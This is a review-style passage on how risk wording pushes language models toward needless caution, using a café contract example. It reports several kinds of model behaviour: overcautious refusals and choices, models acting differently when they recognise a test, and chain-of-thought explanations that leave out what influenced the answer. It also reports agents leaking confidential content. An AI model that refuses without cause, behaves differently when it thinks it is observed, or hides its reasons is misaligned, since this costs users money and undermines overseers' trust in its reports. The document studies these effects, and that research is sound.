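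The order of the options can also affect whether a model chooses at all. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' real gambles, about how much independence an AI system should have, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of requests when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Leaving out refusals would hide this difference, and counting them as safe choices would confuse refusing to answer with choosing the sure option. Refusals need their own column in the results, apart from any requests that a separate safety filter blocked.

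### Models that recognise a test

A choice between $23 and a bag of tickets looks like an experiment, and a model that recognises this may behave differently, as gpt-oss-120B did when the prompt named the framing experiment. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites mixed evidence on this effect. In one study, models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, while in another, such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

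The greatest danger for the four-version test is that risk wording can reveal that it is a test. Words such as "danger" may make a question resemble a safety evaluation, so the model may adjust its answers to suit an evaluation more often under risk wording. A researcher can count how often the model mentions a test in each version and repeat the analysis without those answers, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Setting some items in ordinary work, such as choosing between two guaranteed supplier rebates, would make them look less like a test.

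### Explanations that leave out the cause

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave 15 downloadable models questions along with signs of the user's views, such as a summary or a set of emails. When an answer matched those views, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models mentioned this less often when they had to infer the user's views than when the prompt stated them. They also mentioned it 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the same text came from a software tool instead of the user's message.

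None of these questions was a risk-free task, but the finding suggests that explanations could understate the effect of risk wording, especially when the alarming words are in a document an agent has retrieved. Explanations can also overstate it, as in the auctions, where a prompt about worst cases changed the plans much more than the bids. Showing that wording caused a choice therefore requires comparing choices on the same items under both wordings.

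Even a careful count of explanations depends on which model judges them. When Gema and colleagues replaced their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of answers with an admitted influence rose for every model, but the main differences between conditions remained. In a test of risk wording, the change in how often explanations appeal to risk from one wording to the other would therefore be more reliable than the percentage under either.

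## Getting models to follow the stated facts

Suppose a café owner asks a model to choose between two cleaning contracts and give its reason in one sentence. One contract costs $6,000 a year. The other has a list price of $8,000 and a 28% discount. The same company offers both for the same work and bills at the end of the year. The owner states in the prompt that neither price can change. The discounted contract costs 0.72 × $8,000 = $5,760, so it is $240 cheaper.

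A model might reply, "Take the $6,000 contract, because its price is predictable." This reply picks one contract and gives a one-sentence reason, as instructed, but it answers a different question, which is whether to accept an uncertain price in the hope of saving money. The mistake is easy to miss because caution can be a good answer to that question. An owner who has left the arithmetic to the model sees only a prudent reason, and software that checks the format of replies would accept it. An agent that signed such contracts for hundreds of cafés would lose $240 on each.

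Several changes to the prompt or the model might stop models from seeing risk where there is none. Researchers have tried only one, step-by-step reasoning, on a model valuing guaranteed payments. Support for the others comes from studies of real gambles, of auctions and school places where risk is irrelevant, of refusals, or of people.

### Neutral wording and statements of certainty

The owner could ask "Which contract costs less?" instead of "Which contract is the safer choice?" Ong's experiment with the prisoner's dilemma supports this rewording, because the models followed the altered rules far more often when the prompt left out the game's name and vocabulary. No experiment has compared neutral and cautious wording in a risk-free task.

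Neutral wording may not be enough to make answers stable. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, paraphrased moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas without trying to favour either option. Three small downloadable models still changed their decisions in 11% to 23% of cases on average, depending on the model and which part of the text was reworded. But many of these dilemmas are close calls, and rewording should change fewer decisions when the options differ in price by $240.

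Stating that the outcomes are certain gives the model a fact to rely on. The "no risk" reminder reduced people's bias towards the safe-looking option, but they still made many wrong choices. The closest evidence from models comes from the auctions and school places, where explaining why the feared outcome could not happen seemed to reduce mistakes. The café owner might therefore do better to write "the discount applies to the whole year's bill, and the company cannot withdraw it" than "there is no risk", though nobody has compared the two. "There is no risk" also adds a risk word to the prompt.

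### Calculation before choice

The only direct test is in Zheng's appendix, where GPT-4o valued Oprea's guaranteed payments more accurately when told to reason step by step. The test covered one older model and one kind of task, but step-by-step reasoning suits the café case well, because a model that has written "$6,000" and "$5,760" is less likely to call the second price unpredictable.

To help, a calculation probably has to come before the choice. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less than asking for a one-sentence one, but the models could choose first and calculate afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation than with none. The type of explanation made little difference for more than half of the reasoning models, presumably because they calculate anyway.

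Splitting the answer-or-refuse exam into separate prompts helped when penalties were high but made models too cautious when guessing was better.

### Instructions to decide rationally

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested whether a model chooses better when told to be rational. They gave 16 questions from research on human judgement to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each question about 100 times. Six questions were about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, and ten were about beliefs, such as how much a small sample proves. They counted an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility theory or the laws of probability, and as human-like if it matched the usual human error.

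The researchers tried adding a sentence that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, and another that asked it to think of itself as a real-world retail investor. For three questions about gambles, they also tried two longer additions to the rational-investor sentence. One was a four-step procedure: list the possible levels of wealth, assign each a utility, weight the utilities by their probabilities, and add them up. The other summarized prospect theory and instructed the model to avoid the mistakes the theory describes.

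| Text added | Questions | Compared with | Change in rational answers | Significant at 5% | Change in human-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational investor | 6 on preferences | No addition | +4.3 points | Yes | −4.1 points |
| Rational investor | 10 on beliefs | No addition | +3.3 | No | −0.7 |
| Retail investor | 6 on preferences | No addition | −3.9 | Yes | +1.5 |
| Retail investor | 10 on beliefs | No addition | −0.2 | No | +0.8 |
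| Rational investor | 3 on gambles | No addition | +4.0 | Yes | −2.7 |
| Four-step procedure | 3 on gambles | Rational investor | −9.9 | No | +8.7 |
| Prospect theory summary | 3 on gambles | Rational investor | −28.7 | Yes | +20.4 |

The rational-investor sentence helped only slightly, given that models often gave the human-like answer to a preference question more than half the time. It may work by encouraging calculation. The models labelled their own reasoning as intuitive or analytical, and the sentence raised the share of analytical labels by 11.4 points. Answers with that label were 40 points more likely to be rational. Once the researchers accounted for these labels and the models' stated confidence, the sentence had almost no remaining effect on preference questions. However, a model's label for its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

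Bini and colleagues blame information overload for the failure of the longer prompts. The prospect theory summary may instead have given the models a pattern to copy, as naming the framing experiment seems to have done with gpt-oss-120B. If so, telling a model not to be risk-averse about the contracts could make it more risk-averse.

Two of the six preference questions state no probabilities. One is whether to drive five minutes to save $5, first on a $15 calculator and then on a $125 one. The other is a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. GPT-4 answered the second question consistently every time. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the inconsistent, human-like answers, choosing $100 today over $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. A steady doubt about being paid cannot explain this, because the extra wait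 is one day in both cases.

The researchers pooled the six questions when they measured the effect of the rational-investor sentence, so it is unclear whether the sentence helped with these two. They tested the longer prompts only on gambles. The models are also old, and newer ones are more likely to choose by expected value without being told to.

### Checking a warning against the facts

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent unsure of the facts pause and check them, continue if the check settles the matter, and otherwise hand the decision to a person. So if the café owner's files include a note that "prices may change without notice", a model should look at the contract before acting on the note.

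Xiao's instruction to confirm a warning before stopping is a rule of this kind. The table shows how often agents completed tasks with a false warning under this instruction and under the other two sets of instructions.

| Model | Tasks | Ordinary instructions | Caution first | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Document analysis | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | Document analysis | 67% | 33% | 73% |
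| Gemini 3 Flash | Document analysis | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Publishing | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | Publishing | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Publishing | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The checking rule did much better than the caution-first instruction in most cases, but that instruction is a weak baseline. Compared with ordinary instructions, the rule clearly helped only DeepSeek V4 Pro in the document tasks, and two of the three models did slightly worse with it in the publishing tasks. Each set had only 15 or 16 tasks, so differences of one or two tasks mean little. The experiment also labeled how trustworthy each source was, and a real office may not have such labels.

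A rule like this could make agents too willing to dismiss warnings, so Xiao included seven tasks of each type in which the content really was confidential. In the document tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked nothing under ordinary instructions and leaked in one task under the checking rule, while GPT-5.4 never leaked. In the publishing tasks, the three models together leaked in 9 of 21 cases under ordinary instructions and 6 of 21 under the rule. The results show no sign of a large increase in leaks, but the models leaked in more than a quarter of the publishing cases with either prompt, which is too often to be safe.

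### Changing how the model responds to framing

Changing the model itself might protect users who don't know which words to avoid. VALIGN, the method in *Framing Matters*, adds a system prompt and edits the model's activations while it runs, without retraining the model.

Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark from 24,070 dilemmas, including Supreme Court cases and decisions about which patient to treat first. They noted which option a model chose, then reworded the dilemma to favour the other one. Some versions stressed values that supported the other option, some described its consequences as immediate, and others described the option more vividly. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model changed its decision.

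To prepare VALIGN, the researchers asked each model what values guide its decisions and recorded a pattern of activations, w, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They also compared activations for the original and reworded dilemmas, using the versions about timing and vividness, and found the four directions, v₁ to v₄, that captured most of the difference. When the model makes a decision, a system prompt tells it to step back from urgency, vividness and emotion and rely on its values. The method then changes the activations h at the end of the prompt in two steps:

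h* = h + α × w

h′ = h* − [(h*·v₁)v₁ + (h*·v₂)v₂ + (h*·v₃)v₃ + (h*·v₄)v₄]

The first step is ordinary steering towards the model's stated values. The second step removes any part of the result that lies along the four framing directions.

| Model | Flip rate, no remedy | Told to be objective | System prompt about values only | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
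| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN lowered the flip rate for all three models. For Qwen, a general system prompt about values lowered it nearly as much without any editing. The same kind of instruction in the user's message helped Qwen less and did not help the other two. On the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, VALIGN reduced the rate from 86.1% to 38.2%.

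Telling the models to be objective or to give reasons before deciding made them far less stable. Asking for reasons first raised Qwen's flip rate to 58.3%. This is weak evidence against asking models to calculate first, because a moral dilemma has nothing to calculate. The researchers also report that these prompts shifted the models' answers to the original dilemmas, so framing may not have caused some of the flips.

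A model that always picked the first option would never flip, so a low flip rate does not mean the decisions are good. VALIGN raised accuracy by 0.2 to 8.2 points on one set of triage cases. On conflicts between personal obligations, it raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 16.5 points but lowered Llama's by 4.9 to 14.3. Mistral's accuracy on these conflicts fell by 18.8 points with one type of framing. Some flips may also have been sensible. If a prompt describes one patient's outcome as immediate, that patient may well need treatment first, and a method that suppresses the response to urgent language could make a model miss a real emergency.

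None of the dilemmas was a choice between known payments. The closest evidence for retraining comes from Xue and colleagues, whose method for stopping models from refusing school maths questions also made them less safe.

### When the caution is warranted

The café owner's prompt might be wrong. Suppose the small print ends the discount after three months. The contract then costs three months at $480 and nine at $666.67, or $7,440 in total, which is $1,440 more than the plain $6,000. If q is the probability of such a clause, the expected cost of the discounted contract is

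$5,760 + q × $1,680

This is more than $6,000 when q is above 1/7, or about 14%. q is probably far lower if the owner has read the contract, but it may not be if the claim that the price cannot change comes from the seller's brochure. A model that can open the contract should do so, because the saving is small compared with the possible loss.

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes matching a model's caution to its job, with conservative models for safety-critical work and bolder ones for exploration. That makes sense for real risks, but a bold model would miss the clause as easily as a cautious one if neither read the contract.

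Models can also drop caution they should keep. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models business data that showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. In one scenario, staff wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. Okumura asked for an academic analysis of cause and effect in some prompts and for advice a manager could use in others. Each model answered six scenarios ten times with both kinds of prompt. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal claim, such as another possible cause.

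| Model | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, practical prompt | Practical prompt, second test | After a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the cautious replies to practical prompts came from one scenario, which asked how the firm should judge whether to adopt AI. The other five scenarios asked for help proposing or justifying a plan, and only 1 of 200 replies to them was cautious. In the second test, Okumura followed each practical reply with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." This request restored caution in most cases, although it didn't name any particular flaw in the data.

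The academic prompt also told the models to consider causal relationships, which is close to what the scoring rewarded, so the contrast reflects that instruction as well as the change of setting. Okumura did not try a plain "please reconsider", so the second question might have helped regardless of what it mentioned. The prompts were all in Japanese and about AI in business, and one of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored every reply. Even so, the models could recognise the problem but rarely mentioned it when a manager wanted a plan.

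Remedies for needless caution could make this worse, especially instructions to be decisive or to ignore risk. Okumura's follow-up named the kind of doubt to consider, and a prompt about the contracts could do the same by asking whether any term allows the price to change. That question gives a model a reason to mention the three-month clause if there is one, without encouraging it to invent one.

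Testing for both errors requires pairs of tasks like those of Liu and colleagues, in which one change makes it wrong to go ahead. In their scoring, an agent gets credit for caution only if it refuses or asks for clarification, not if it stops silently or voices doubts while carrying out the action. For the café, one version of the discounted contract would fix the discount for the year and the other would end it after three months. A model that always picks the $6,000 contract is too cautious in the first version, and one that always picks the discounted contract has missed the clause in the second.
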